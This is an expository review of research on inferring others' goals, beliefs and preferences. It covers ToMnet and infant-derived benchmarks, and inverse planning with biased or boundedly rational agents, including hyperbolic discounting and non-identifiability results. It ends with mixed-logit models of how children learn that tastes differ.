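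In the test, an agent passes its favourite blue object on the way to the star. If the objects change places within its view, it becomes much less likely to turn back, but if they change places out of view, it turns back as before, like Sally returning to the basket. ToMnet predicted both reactions, even though its input showed where the blue object really was. In ordinary mazes, its predictions distinguished between seen and unseen changes less sharply than the agents' behaviour did, and it overestimated the effect of distant changes. When trained on agents with different ranges of sight, it inferred roughly how far each could see from that agent's past behaviour.

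ToMnet produced the same pattern even when no objects had changed places during its training, so it cannot have memorised how agents react to such changes. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this their most surprising result. But an agent in these mazes misses a change only when it happens more than two squares away, so a network could pass the test by learning that agents return to where their favourite object was when they last came close to it. That rule would fail if someone told the agent about the move, whereas a person who understood beliefs would adjust their prediction.

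*Mind the gap* (2022) argues that, across research on theory of mind in neural networks, the tasks have been so narrow that networks can succeed through shortcuts. It recommends testing networks in complex, open-ended environments and examining what their internal parts represent.

ToMnet could also learn to describe beliefs directly. The researchers trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, then trained ToMnet to predict these reports from the agents' behaviour. It learned that agents with a narrower view were more likely to have false beliefs. This training required a record of the agents' beliefs, and nobody has such a record for people. The researchers suggest that people's knowledge of their own mental states, though biased and noisy, might be a sufficient substitute.

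### Are 32 million examples really necessary?

Jara-Ettinger argued in his 2019 review that networks learn about minds far less efficiently than people do. By his count, the best network needed 32 million training examples to infer goals as well as a six-month-old. An infant who learned this way would need almost 175,000 labelled examples a day.

The total matches ToMnet's training settings, which were two million batches of 16 examples each. Spread over six months, that is about 175,000 examples a day. But the total counts every time the network received an example, and some examples may have been repeats. Fewer examples might also have been enough, because the researchers picked plausible settings without tuning them. For the agents that ignored their surroundings, they used only 640,000 examples. They did not compare ToMnet with infants.

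"Labelled" is also misleading. In the goal experiments, the label was what the agent did next, which an infant can see by continuing to watch. Only the version that described beliefs needed labels that an onlooker couldn't get.

Even so, an infant awake for ten hours a day would have to take in nearly five examples a second to see as many as ToMnet did. Jara-Ettinger's comparison is a fair objection to ToMnet as an account of how children come to understand people.

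ToMnet trains on millions of examples, but once it is trained, one journey by a new agent can be enough for it to predict what that agent will do. By comparison, the infants who judged desire by effort saw six short scenes. A Bayesian planner can also work from a few observations, usually with little or no training, but only because the researcher has already supplied the general knowledge that ToMnet learns from its examples.

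### Tests built from infant experiments

If ToMnet-like systems had acquired general knowledge of agents, they should pass the tests that psychologists give to infants. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, published in 2021, turned several of these tests into animations in a simple grid. In each episode, a program receives eight short scenes of an agent behaving consistently, such as always going to a blue object and not a red one. It then has to tell an expected ending from a surprising one. Guessing would get half the pairs right.

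In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) compared their model with three networks. Two had learned to predict an agent's actions, and the third had learned to predict the next frame of a video.

| What the observer should expect | Bayesian model | Action network 1 | Action network 2 | Video network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
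| Agents move efficiently unless they have shown otherwise | 96.0% | 88.8% | 82.5% | 83.1% |
| An agent keeps its preferences | 99.7% | 26.3% | 48.3% | 47.6% |
| Preferences belong to one agent, not all | 99.2% | 48.7% | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| An agent takes what it can reach | 99.7% | 76.9% | 81.6% | 74.0% |
| An agent does what is needed first, such as using a key | 98.5% | 67.0% | 77.9% | 79.9% |

The Bayesian model is inverse planning with an extra layer. It learns how efficient each agent is, as a value of $\beta$, and how likely the agent is to choose each object. If there are $G$ objects and the agent has chosen object $g$ in $n_g$ of $N$ earlier scenes, the model expects it to choose $g$ again with probability

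$$P(g) = \frac{1 + n_g}{G + N}$$

If an agent has chosen the blue one of two objects eight times, the model gives a 90% probability that blue is its goal. If the agent then goes to the red object, this estimate changes by about 90 percentage points, compared with 10 if it goes to the blue one. The model treats such a large change as surprise. For a new agent, the estimate starts again at 50%, so neither choice is very surprising. Two other measures track sudden changes in efficiency and moves that the model cannot explain at all.

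The networks' failure on preferences is surprising, because eight scenes of the same choice should be enough to infer a preference. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* describes a possible reason.

This 2025 paper reports a study in which infants expected agents to seek particular objects, whereas AI models often predicted that the agents would go to particular places. It also cites 2024 work that added more tasks and again found that neural networks had limited ability to attribute goals.

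The comparison favored the Bayesian model, though, because it received the exact positions of everything on the screen and its designers had built in the rules for walls, keys and locks. They also tuned its measure of surprise on 220 artificial episodes, some with implausible endings, which the benchmark's training videos don't contain. The scores show that eight scenes are enough for a model with the right assumptions, but not that a network could never learn those assumptions.

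AGENT, another benchmark from 2021, puts more weight on generalisation by also testing programs on types of scene they were not trained on. AGENT evaluates an extended version of ToMnet and a Bayesian planner that can simulate simple physics. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude from both benchmarks that networks with few built-in assumptions often fail to generalise as people do, while inverse planning does better in the settings its designers have modelled.

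Jara-Ettinger suggested combining the two approaches. A network would quickly generate guesses about what an agent wants or believes, and a planner would then check and refine them. Two recent systems also combine learning with explicit structure, though neither follows his design exactly.

### Separate places for beliefs and desires

ToMnet's summaries are lists of numbers with no fixed meaning, so nobody can change one belief and see how the prediction changes. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a network that must output explicit estimates of an agent's desires and beliefs before it predicts where the agent is going. Its simulated pedestrians choose among 24 destinations, such as a place to eat, and may wrongly believe that up to five are closed. The network infers beliefs by comparing an agent's long-term habits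 with its recent journeys. For example, an agent that has stopped going to a favourite café may believe it has closed.

The researchers trained the network on 2,040 journeys by 15 agents, labelled with the true desires and beliefs behind each one. They used an informed inverse planner as an approximate upper limit, because it was given the rule the simulated pedestrians use to choose their routes. Halfway through journeys by familiar agents, the network predicted the right destination 36.3% of the time and the planner 34.8%. The planner could do worse because it had to estimate each agent's preferences from past visits. With new agents, the planner was more accurate, at 40.4% against 36.1%. Once the whole route was visible, the planner reached 93.1% on familiar agents and the network 55.6%.

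The network learned desires much more easily than beliefs. When Doering and colleagues replaced an agent's desires with those typical for another kind of place, the predicted probability of going to such a place rose by about 15 percentage points. When they told the network that the agent believed its destination was closed, the predicted probability of going there fell by only 1.5 points, or 2.4 for new agents. Agents in the simulation never go to a place they believe is closed, so the probability should have fallen to zero.

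The network's belief reports were also weak. They were right for 76.1% of places, while a program that always answered "open" would score at least 79%, though it would never detect the false beliefs that the network sometimes found. Removing beliefs from the network barely changed how well it predicted destinations. Its advantage over ToMnet is a set of desires that researchers can read and edit. But it needs a fixed list of places, and it has to learn from true mental states, which only a simulation can provide.

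### Writing a program for each agent

We can often predict people without thinking about their minds at all. When someone steps onto a pedestrian crossing, we expect them to reach the other side, whatever they want or believe. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, built a system called ROTE around such routines. A large language model receives a record of an agent's moves and writes many short computer programs that could have produced them. Each program $\lambda$ picks one action $a_i$ for each observation $o_i$, and ROTE weighs the programs by Bayes' rule:

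$$P(\lambda \mid \text{history}) \;\propto\; P(\lambda) \prod_i P(a_i \mid o_i, \lambda)$$

ROTE allows for slips by giving the program's chosen action a probability of $1-\epsilon$ and dividing $\epsilon$ equally among the others. With six possible actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, each correct prediction multiplies the program's likelihood by 0.9 and each wrong one by 0.02. After 20 moves, a program that got every move right would be 2,025 times as probable as one that started out equally probable but got two wrong.

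To test ROTE on human behaviour, the researchers asked ten people to act out ten routines in a grid, such as patrolling the walls or collecting coloured blocks. Another 25 people watched 20 moves and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted the next move about as accurately as these people did, and more accurately than either a network trained to imitate such agents or an inverse planner that used a language model. It predicted some repetitive routines better than people did, but people were better when the agent had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, which is the kind of case where theory of mind should help most.

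ROTE can reuse its programs when the same agent appears in a new grid, though it loses some accuracy. Its first prediction is slow because the language model has to write the programs, but running them afterwards takes little time.

ROTE gives up any account of the agent's reasons. A program may predict that a woman will keep circling a room, but it does not represent whether she is guarding the room or looking for her keys. Jha and colleagues argue that if beliefs are tendencies to act, predicting those tendencies may amount to inferring beliefs, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the programs resemble the way people reason about minds. ROTE needs only about 20 moves from a new agent, but its language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text and code.

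## Procrastinators and mistaken planners: inferring preferences from flawed choices

A program can predict what a person will do next and still be wrong about what they want. Suppose Alice sets off for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way and eats there. She may have wanted a doughnut all along, or she may have wanted the café and given in to temptation. The softmax rule allows for random mistakes but not for temptation, so after enough lunches like this one, an observer who relied on it would conclude that Alice likes doughnuts best.

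Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. They built a planner with two human failings, ignorance and inconsistency over time, and inferred these failings together with the agent's preferences.

### Giving in to a doughnut

The inconsistency comes from hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward $U$ that is $d$ steps away is worth only

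$$\frac{U}{1 + kd}$$

to the agent now. The constant $k$ sets how impatient the agent is. If $k = 1$ and $d$ counts days, \$100 today beats \$110 tomorrow, which is worth only \$55 now. But \$110 in 31 days beats \$100 in 30 days, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum and changes its mind on day 30. The discounting in an ordinary MDP never causes such reversals. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that this is the only form of discounting that never does.

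In the main example, the doughnut shop has two branches. To illustrate the temptation with made-up numbers, suppose one branch is 2 steps from Alice's starting point and the other is 3 steps away, on the direct road to the café, which is 5 steps away. A doughnut is worth 10 to her, a meal at the café is worth 25, $k = 1$ and walking carries no penalty. At the start, the meal's discounted value is 25/6, or about 4.2, and the nearest doughnut's is 10/3, or about 3.3, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the second branch, the doughnut is worth 10 and the meal, still 2 steps away, is worth only 8.3, so she goes in.

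Evans and colleagues call an agent like Alice naive, because she expects to weigh things in the future as she does now. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She foresees her own weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the second branch. If that route takes 6 steps, the meal is worth 3.6 at the start, still more than the nearest doughnut. If it took 7 steps, the meal would be worth 3.1, and Beth would go straight to the nearest doughnut.

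With these distances, Alice would pass up the nearest branch and stop at the second only if the café meal was worth between two and three times as much to her as a doughnut. An observer who considers this kind of planner can therefore treat her eating a doughnut there as evidence that she prefers the café.

The model applies Bayes' rule to every combination of rewards, starting beliefs, impatience, noise and type of agent (consistent, naive or sophisticated), so it doesn't assume that Alice is naive. Her walk also fits someone who likes doughnuts best and didn't know about the nearer branch. Beth's detour fits someone who was hoping to eat at a noodle shop on the way and didn't know it was closed.

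### Do onlookers make the same allowances?

In the first of three experiments, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's and rated four explanations of it. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. But they had already seen two lunches that suggested a preference for the café and knew that the agent had accurate information, so few other explanations were left.

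In the second experiment, people wrote their own explanations without this help, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. False beliefs and simple preferences, such as liking one branch better than the other, now ranked above temptation. The model's top three explanations were the same as people's in both cases. It ranked temptation lower because temptation explains Alice's walk only if the meal's value falls within a narrow range, like the two to three doughnuts above.

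In the third experiment, 50 people saw an agent eat at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after taking Beth's detour. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, whereas a model without inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Among participants, 54% (±7 points) said the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but the data can't rule out an even split. If people had only counted choices, most would have said doughnuts, so the result is some evidence against counting. It is weaker evidence for the model, because guessing would also produce an even split.

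### Three explanations that fit everything

Evans and colleagues chose which failings their agents could have. An observer who allows for any failing faces a problem of identifiability, because even unlimited data on behaviour may not single out one explanation. A reward of zero everywhere, for instance, always fits. Some ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. Other ambiguity disappears when the observer watches an optimal agent in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified a kind that remains even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation.

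They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where the planner $p$ turns the reward function $R$ into a policy $\pi$. The planner contains all the person's rationality and all their biases. For any policy whatever, at least three pairs fit perfectly:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | She always does exactly what she wants |
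| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | She always does exactly what she least wants |
| Indifferent: follows the policy whatever the rewards are | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing |

Reversing both parts of the correct pair gives another pair that fits the behaviour equally well. If Alice loves the café and is fairly good at getting what she loves, she would behave the same way if she hated the café and were equally good at getting what she hates.

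These explanations look absurd, and the usual way to dismiss absurd explanations is Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity $K$ of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces any fitting pair can also produce the policy with one short extra instruction, which applies the planner to the reward. So for some small constant $c_1$,

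$$K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + c_1$$

Each pair in the table can in turn be built from the policy with a few extra lines, so its complexity is at most $K(\pi) + c_2$. Putting the two together,

$$K(\text{pair in the table}) \le K(p,R) + c_1 + c_2$$

for every pair $(p,R)$ that fits. No explanation can be much simpler than the three in the table. Simplicity can't reject the mirror image either, because it differs from the correct pair only by two minus signs.

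Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is more complex than the three in the table, because it has to specify every bias and its size. It would have to record, for instance, that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If the correct pair needed 100 more bits, a prior that halves with each bit would make it $2^{100}$ times less probable. Even if the conjecture is wrong, simplicity gives no strong reason to prefer the correct pair. The proof does require a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which a single character stood for the correct pair. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't solve the problem.

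### Do shared assumptions rescue human observers?

People judge each other's desires and mistakes every day, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about how desires lead to actions. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, go beyond a preference for simple explanations, and people could not have learned them from observing behaviour.

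Under Bayes' rule, observing behaviour can't change the relative odds of two explanations that predict it equally well, so the choice between them depends on the observer's prior assumptions. Suppose one explanation is that Alice pursues what she wants, and the other is that she avoids it, with both predicting the same lunch choices. An observer who starts out 50% sure of the first will stay at 50%, and one who starts out 99% sure will still be 99% sure after watching her choose lunch a million times.

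The experiments suggest that people share such assumptions. Even infants expect agents to move efficiently, and adults agreed about Tim's goal when there were balls for him to sort. When Evans and colleagues let people write their own explanations, few fell outside the researchers' four categories.

But the agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people disagreed about which choices were rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. The near-even split over the café and the doughnut shop fits this pattern. People's shared assumptions seem strong enough to rule out the idea that Alice always does what she least wants, but not to settle whether she entered the doughnut shop out of weakness or fondness for doughnuts.

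A model's agreement with observers does not show that the observers are right. Evans and colleagues used onlookers' judgments as their standard of accuracy, and they called finding an alternative a priority. Asking Alice what she values would help, but people's accounts of their own values can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

Examining an agent's decision procedure might reveal its preferences in some cases. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player with a very strong hand calls. She may want the money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. These desires are opposites, but the first procedure uses her cards and the second uses his behaviour. Someone who could inspect the procedure and knew what each part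 of it stood for would know which she wanted. Human observers can't inspect it, though they know what it is like to want something and fail to get it. Treating others as similar to oneself is a plausible source of the shared assumptions, but others' behaviour alone can't confirm that they are similar.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that, for the standard planners, an observer with a nearly correct model of the planner is not guaranteed to infer a nearly correct reward.

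In one of their examples, an agent can go straight to its destination or stop somewhere on the way. Suppose the direct trip is worth 5, the first leg of the longer trip 0 and the second leg 10, and the agent's discount factor is 0.9. The longer trip is then worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent prefers it. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.89 could explain this choice equally well with a reward of 899 for the first leg and −1,000 for the second, because 899 − 0.89 × 1,000 is also 9. But with the agent's real discount factor, those rewards make the longer trip worth 899 − 900 = −1. A helper who knew the real discount factor and used the inferred rewards would wrongly send the agent straight to its destination.

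Similar trouble arises if the observer is slightly wrong about the effects of actions. Suppose the agent is on a slippery floor, where a step to the right goes straight, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. The average reward for stepping right is 1 if every outcome has a reward of 1, but also if going straight has a reward of −1 and each diagonal has a reward of 2. An observer who thinks the floor isn't slippery would take the first reward function to mean that the agent likes stepping right, and the second to mean that the agent dislikes it.

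Skalse and Abate measured errors in the inferred reward on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. If the assumed discount factor or effects of actions are even slightly wrong, the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, which is about how much two unrelated reward functions typically differ. Tiny errors in the observed policy can also lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

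A wrong $\beta$ does no such harm when the observer knows the whole policy. An observer who assumes twice the real $\beta$ infers rewards half their real size, but ranks them in the same order. When the observer has seen only a few steps, as in the office corridor, the choice of $\beta$ matters a great deal.

These are worst cases, and a prior that favours modest rewards would make 899 and −1,000 unlikely. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the problem, as long as the true reward is still among them. The maze experiments restricted the possible rewards severely, so their success is little evidence of how well inverse planning would work with an open-ended set.

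An observer may know how the world works when the agent doesn't. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) infer both an agent's reward and its model of the world. Without a prior, they can't tell whether the agent values an outcome highly or is too optimistic about achieving it. For example, someone who keeps buying lottery tickets may love gambling or may overestimate the chance of winning. They add a prior, with adjustable strength, that the agent's model is accurate, but they say this only partly solves the problem. They tested the method on simulated robots, not on people.

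### Planners that look only a few steps ahead

Many human mistakes come from not thinking far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modelled agents that search for a plan until they run out of patience, carry out the best partial plan they have found, and then search again. The amount of searching varies at random. At each point in the search, the agent is more likely to explore a state $s$ if it seems to lie on a cheap route to the goal $g$:

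$$P(\text{explore } s) \propto e^{-[c(s) + h(s,g)]/\nu}$$

Here $c(s)$ is the cost of reaching $s$, $h(s,g)$ is a rough estimate of the remaining distance, and $\nu$ sets how random the search is.

An agent with limited planning can fail permanently. In one maze, the agent wants a blue gem and uses its only key on a door that brings it closer, without noticing that it needs two more keys from elsewhere. A standard model has to treat this choice as a slip because a perfect planner would never make it, but a limited planner might well make it while trying to reach the blue gem.

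The observer keeps a set of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the agent has reached the end of it, and it drops guesses that don't match what the agent does, so it doesn't have to solve the whole planning problem for every goal. The table shows how often each method's top guess was right halfway through a journey, with the average computing time per step in brackets.

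| Task and number of goals | Limited planner | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with the journeys known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 56% (2.6 s) | 42% (0.2 s) | 44% (0.1 s) |
| Doors, keys and gems (3) | 74% (0.9 s) | 33% (154 s) | 60% (7.0 s) |
| Block Words (5) | 84% (4.2 s) | 49% (64 s) | 80% (2.1 s) |
| Attacks on computer servers (20) | 87% (28 s) | 5% (1,069 s) | 100% (6.0 s) |

The last column is a benchmark, since nobody knows a journey in advance. Three-quarters of the way through, this version was more accurate than the limited planner in all four tasks. The comparison also favoured the limited planner, because that planner had generated the imperfect journeys with the same settings. A fairer test used 30 journeys from each of five people. Three-quarters of the way through these, the method picked the right gem 79% of the time and the right word 73%.

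To see whether the model's inferences also resemble people's, the researchers asked eight people to judge an agent's goal during ten journeys, six of which involved poor or failed plans. The limited planner's answers correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL with the journeys known in advance. In one journey, the agent turned back to fetch a key it needed for the blue gem. People and the limited planner both switched to blue, but Bayesian IRL still rated the yellow gem more likely, because the softmax rule treats undoing a step as a fairly likely slip. This case shows why the limited planner matched people better, though a pilot study this small can't establish how much better.

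The later Block Words study with an open-ended list of words used a newer version of this agent. At each step, the agent improves its policy with a limited search and then chooses an action by the softmax rule, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could allow for slips in acting as well as short-sighted planning. Neither version accounts for temptation. Each assumes that people err in particular ways, and the inferred goal may be wrong if they err in other ways.

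### People who are still finding out what they like

Someone new to a film service may try several genres before learning that they like thrillers. In May 2026, two groups of researchers published proofs about what an observer can learn without seeing expert behaviour.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, considered an observer who sees a learner's choices but not the rewards they bring. Their first kind of learner is "no-regret", which means that its average loss from not always choosing the best action shrinks to zero. For simple repeated choices, where $R(a)$ is the reward of action $a$ and $a_t$ is the choice at time $t$,

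$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(a_t) \le f(T), \qquad \frac{f(T)}{T} \to 0$$

The observer can learn which action is best by assuming it is the one the learner took last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who acts on this assumption loses at most $1 + f(T)$ in total.

The observer can't be sure of learning anything more. A diner who orders soup every day may like only soup or may like every dish equally, and has no regrets in either case. Because the diner's choices would be the same, no method can guarantee that its estimate of the full reward function will become accurate with time.

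The second kind of learner chooses by the softmax rule, using estimates of the rewards that gradually become correct. Here the less popular choices are informative. If the learner has chosen $a$ a total of $n_a$ times, the observer can estimate

$$R(a) - R(a') \approx \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{n_a}{n_{a'}}$$

If a viewer has chosen 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 dramas, and $\beta = 1$, a thriller is worth about 0.7 more to them than a comedy and 1.8 more than a drama. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the average error of such estimates shrinks towards zero if the learner's own estimates improve fast enough. The observer must also know $\beta$, fix the total of the rewards, and have seen every option chosen at least once. Similar results hold when actions change the situation. It is still unknown whether an observer can also guarantee accurate predictions of the learner's eventual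 choice probabilities.

A learner who stops making mistakes reveals less about their preferences than one who keeps making them at the rates the softmax rule predicts. But the formula is only as accurate as the softmax rule, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that the rule does not capture the limits on human reasoning.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use several imperfect demonstrators without assuming any rule for their mistakes. Each demonstrator has a stated limit on how far they fall short of the best possible reward. A reward function remains possible if it keeps every demonstrator within their limit. Suppose the rewards of two cafés, A and B, add up to 1, and a woman goes to A 90% of the time. If she falls short by at most 0.1, B's reward can exceed A's by at most 0.11. Adding a demonstrator can rule out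 more reward functions but can never restore one already ruled out.

Kim and colleagues proved that the surviving reward functions come close to making the best behaviour optimal in two cases. In the first, some mixture of the demonstrators is close to the best behaviour and their limits are small. In the second, no demonstrator needs to be close to the best, but together they must show enough of the alternatives, and their stated limits must be nearly exact. Kim and colleagues also constructed cases where maximum entropy IRL keeps a fixed error even though their method recovers the right set almost perfectly.

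All of this depends on the limits being correct. If the woman much prefers B and goes to A out of habit, she may fall short by as much as 0.9, and a stated limit of 0.1 would rule out her real preference. To state the limit correctly, someone has to know how badly she chooses before knowing what she wants. A reward that is the same everywhere is also never ruled out, so Kim and colleagues need extra conditions to select a more informative one. The method also assumes that all the demonstrators want the same thing, although people's tastes often differ.

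## Preferences that differ from person to person

Suppose half the people in an office choose café A over café B 90% of the time, and the other half choose A 10% of the time. A model that pools everyone's choices, as the taxi study did with its 25 drivers, gives each person a 50% chance of choosing A. Under the softmax rule, a 50% chance means the cafés are equally good, so the model wrongly describes everyone as indifferent.

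A model with two types of people also starts with a 50% probability that a newcomer will pick A, but it updates that prediction after each choice she makes. If she picks A once, the probability that she belongs to the half who like A rises to 90%. The probability that she picks A next time is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If she picks A a second time, the probability that she picks it again rises to 89%.

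An observer has to see the same people choose more than once to discover that there are two types. If everyone has chosen only once, half the choices are for café A whether the office contains two types or only indifferent people. With two choices each, 82% of people in the two-type office pick the same café both times, compared with 50% in the office where everyone is indifferent.

### A model from economics

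Economists have long had this problem with consumers. Their mixed multinomial logit model, or mixed logit, treats each person's tastes as a draw from a population. Person $i$ gives weights $w_i$ to the features of the options, such as price or size, and option $j$ has features $x_j$. Each person follows the softmax rule, and the prediction for a stranger averages over the population's tastes $p(w)$:

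$$P(j) = \int \frac{e^{w \cdot x_j}}{\sum_{j'} e^{w \cdot x_{j'}}}\, p(w)\, dw$$

The office is a simple case in which $w$ has only two possible values. Economists have used the model to study how people choose cars, telephone services and refrigerators. Unlike most of the researchers discussed so far, they interpret the softmax rule by assuming that people always pick the option they value most, but that the observer can't see part of what they value. If the hidden part follows a certain distribution, people's choices look random in exactly the way the softmax rule describes.

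In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) proposed that young children infer other people's tastes as this model would. The child in their model assumes that each person's weights come from a bell curve centred on zero, and revises its estimates of them by Bayes' rule after seeing what the person picks. The model has few adjustable settings, and the main one, the width of the curve, has little effect on the results. They applied the model to experiments that members of the team had run with children.

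In an experiment by Tamar Kushnir and colleagues, three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five toys of the same kind out of a box. They then chose one of three toys to give him. Each child did this twice, so a child who guessed would pick the kind he had taken 0.67 times on average.

| Share of the box made up of the squirrel's toy | Chance that an indifferent squirrel picks it five times | Times children gave him that toy (out of 2) |
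|---|---|---|
| 100% | Certain | 0.96 |
| 50% | 1 in 32 | 1.29 |
| 18% | About 1 in 5,300 | 1.67 |

The squirrel did the same thing each time, but children took it as stronger evidence of a preference when the toy he chose was rare. *A rational model of preference learning and choice prediction by children*, a 2008 version of the work by Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.93 between the model's predictions and the children's choices. The main mismatch was in the first row, where the squirrel had no other toy to choose, so his picks should not have been evidence of a preference. The children's 0.96 was not significantly above chance, but it may reflect an assumption that he could have left the toys alone. Giving the model one unseen alternative raised the correlation to 0.95. The researchers added this alternative after seeing the data, but it leads to a testable prediction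 that the preference should disappear if children know the squirrel has to take something.

Christine Fawcett and Lori Markson tested whether two-year-olds use other people's tastes to guide their own choices. Each child saw two adults with opposite tastes, one of whom liked the toys that most children find more interesting. Each adult then looked at a toy hidden from the child and called it her favourite. Children tended to choose the hidden toy of the adult who shared their own tastes. They did the same with hidden books, but not when the new objects were of a very different kind, such as food after toys. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the children's choices. Recommendation systems use the same kind of inference when they suggest products to one customer based on another's purchases.

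A simpler explanation of the squirrel results is that children notice when someone isn't picking at random and conclude that the person likes the toy, without judging how much. In 2008, Lucas and colleagues described a test that could separate the two explanations, and Hu and colleagues later ran such a test with 31 preschoolers. A puppet chose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. The puppet had picked B more often in total, but 86% of the children said it preferred A. They seem to have judged the strength of its preferences from how consistent its choices were, as the model predicts.

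### When children learn that tastes differ

All of these children already knew that people like different things. In a 1997 experiment by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik, an adult showed pleasure at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then held out a hand and asked for some food. Only 12.5% of the 14-month-olds offered broccoli, compared with 69% of the 18-month-olds. The younger ones mostly offered crackers, which they liked themselves.

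Lucas and colleagues explain the change as a rational response to growing evidence. Their simulated child compares a simple theory, in which everyone has the same tastes, with a more flexible one, in which each person has their own. As with subgoals, the flexible theory becomes more probable than the simple one under Bayes' rule only when the simple one fits the evidence clearly worse.

Suppose a child picks crackers 9 times out of 10 and her mother picks them 7 times out of 10. If every rate of picking crackers was equally likely beforehand, a shared rate is 1.4 times as probable as separate rates. If the counts are 90 and 70 out of 100, separate rates are about 80 times as probable as a shared one. So a young child whose family has broadly similar tastes could be right, given the evidence so far, to think that everyone likes what she likes.

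The simulation shows that evidence alone could produce the change, though the researchers themselves chose the family's tastes and the features of the foods. It also predicted that children with very little evidence would start out more willing to offer broccoli, which Repacholi and Gopnik did not find. The predictions were closer to the children's choices when the simple theory started with a probability of 90%.

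A study by Lili Ma and Fei Xu gives more direct support. When 16-month-olds saw an adult repeatedly choose a boring toy although more exciting ones were available, 44% later offered the adult a boring toy, compared with 9% when the boring toy had been the only option. Lucas and colleagues also predict that children who see more disagreement about what is nice will learn sooner that tastes differ. A training study could test this.

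### What a single choice reveals

We often have to guess a stranger's tastes from one choice. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, showed 85 students 47 choices and asked them to rank the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked an item called X. The items were candies for about half of the students and electric shocks for the rest, who instead judged how well the chooser could tolerate shock X.

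In a simplified example from the paper, each candy is worth either 1 or 2 to the chooser, and the observer starts with a 40% probability that candy X is worth 2. If the chooser takes X over candy A, the probability rises to 51%. If she takes X over both A and B, it rises to 56%, because she has turned down more alternatives. If she takes a bag containing X and A over one containing B, it rises only to 45%, because she may have wanted A or more candy. If both bags contain X, it stays at 40%.

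The full model's rankings correlated with the students' average rankings at 0.98 for candies and 0.90 for shocks, without any parameters fitted to their answers. Jern and colleagues compared it with a model that does not represent the chooser's decision and instead adds up ten weighted cues, such as the number of options the chooser rejected. On choices not used to fit its weights, the cue model's correlations averaged 0.77 for candies and 0.69 for shocks. A version that favoured fewer cues and smaller weights reached 0.85 and 0.88, so it nearly matched the full model for shocks.

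In the shock condition, 21 of the 39 students gave rankings that a single cue predicted better than the decision model did, and the best cue varied between students. This comparison favours the cues, because the researchers picked the best one for each student after seeing that student's ranking. But some students probably did rely on a single cue, in which case the correlation of 0.90 describes an average over people who reasoned in different ways.

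### Sorting journeys by what people want

Engineers often have recordings from many people with no labels to show who wanted what. One remedy, which Monica Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used in 2011, is to cluster the recordings by intention. The program starts with a guess at the reward weights $w_k$ of each type of person and the share $p_k$ of recordings that come from that type. It then works out the probability that trajectory $\zeta_i$ came from type $k$:

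$$q_{ik} = \frac{p_k\, P(\zeta_i \mid w_k)}{\sum_{k'} p_{k'}\, P(\zeta_i \mid w_{k'})}$$

The same calculation put the newcomer in the half who like A. Next, the program uses IRL to refit each type's weights, counting each trajectory in proportion to $q_{ik}$. It repeats both steps until the results converge.

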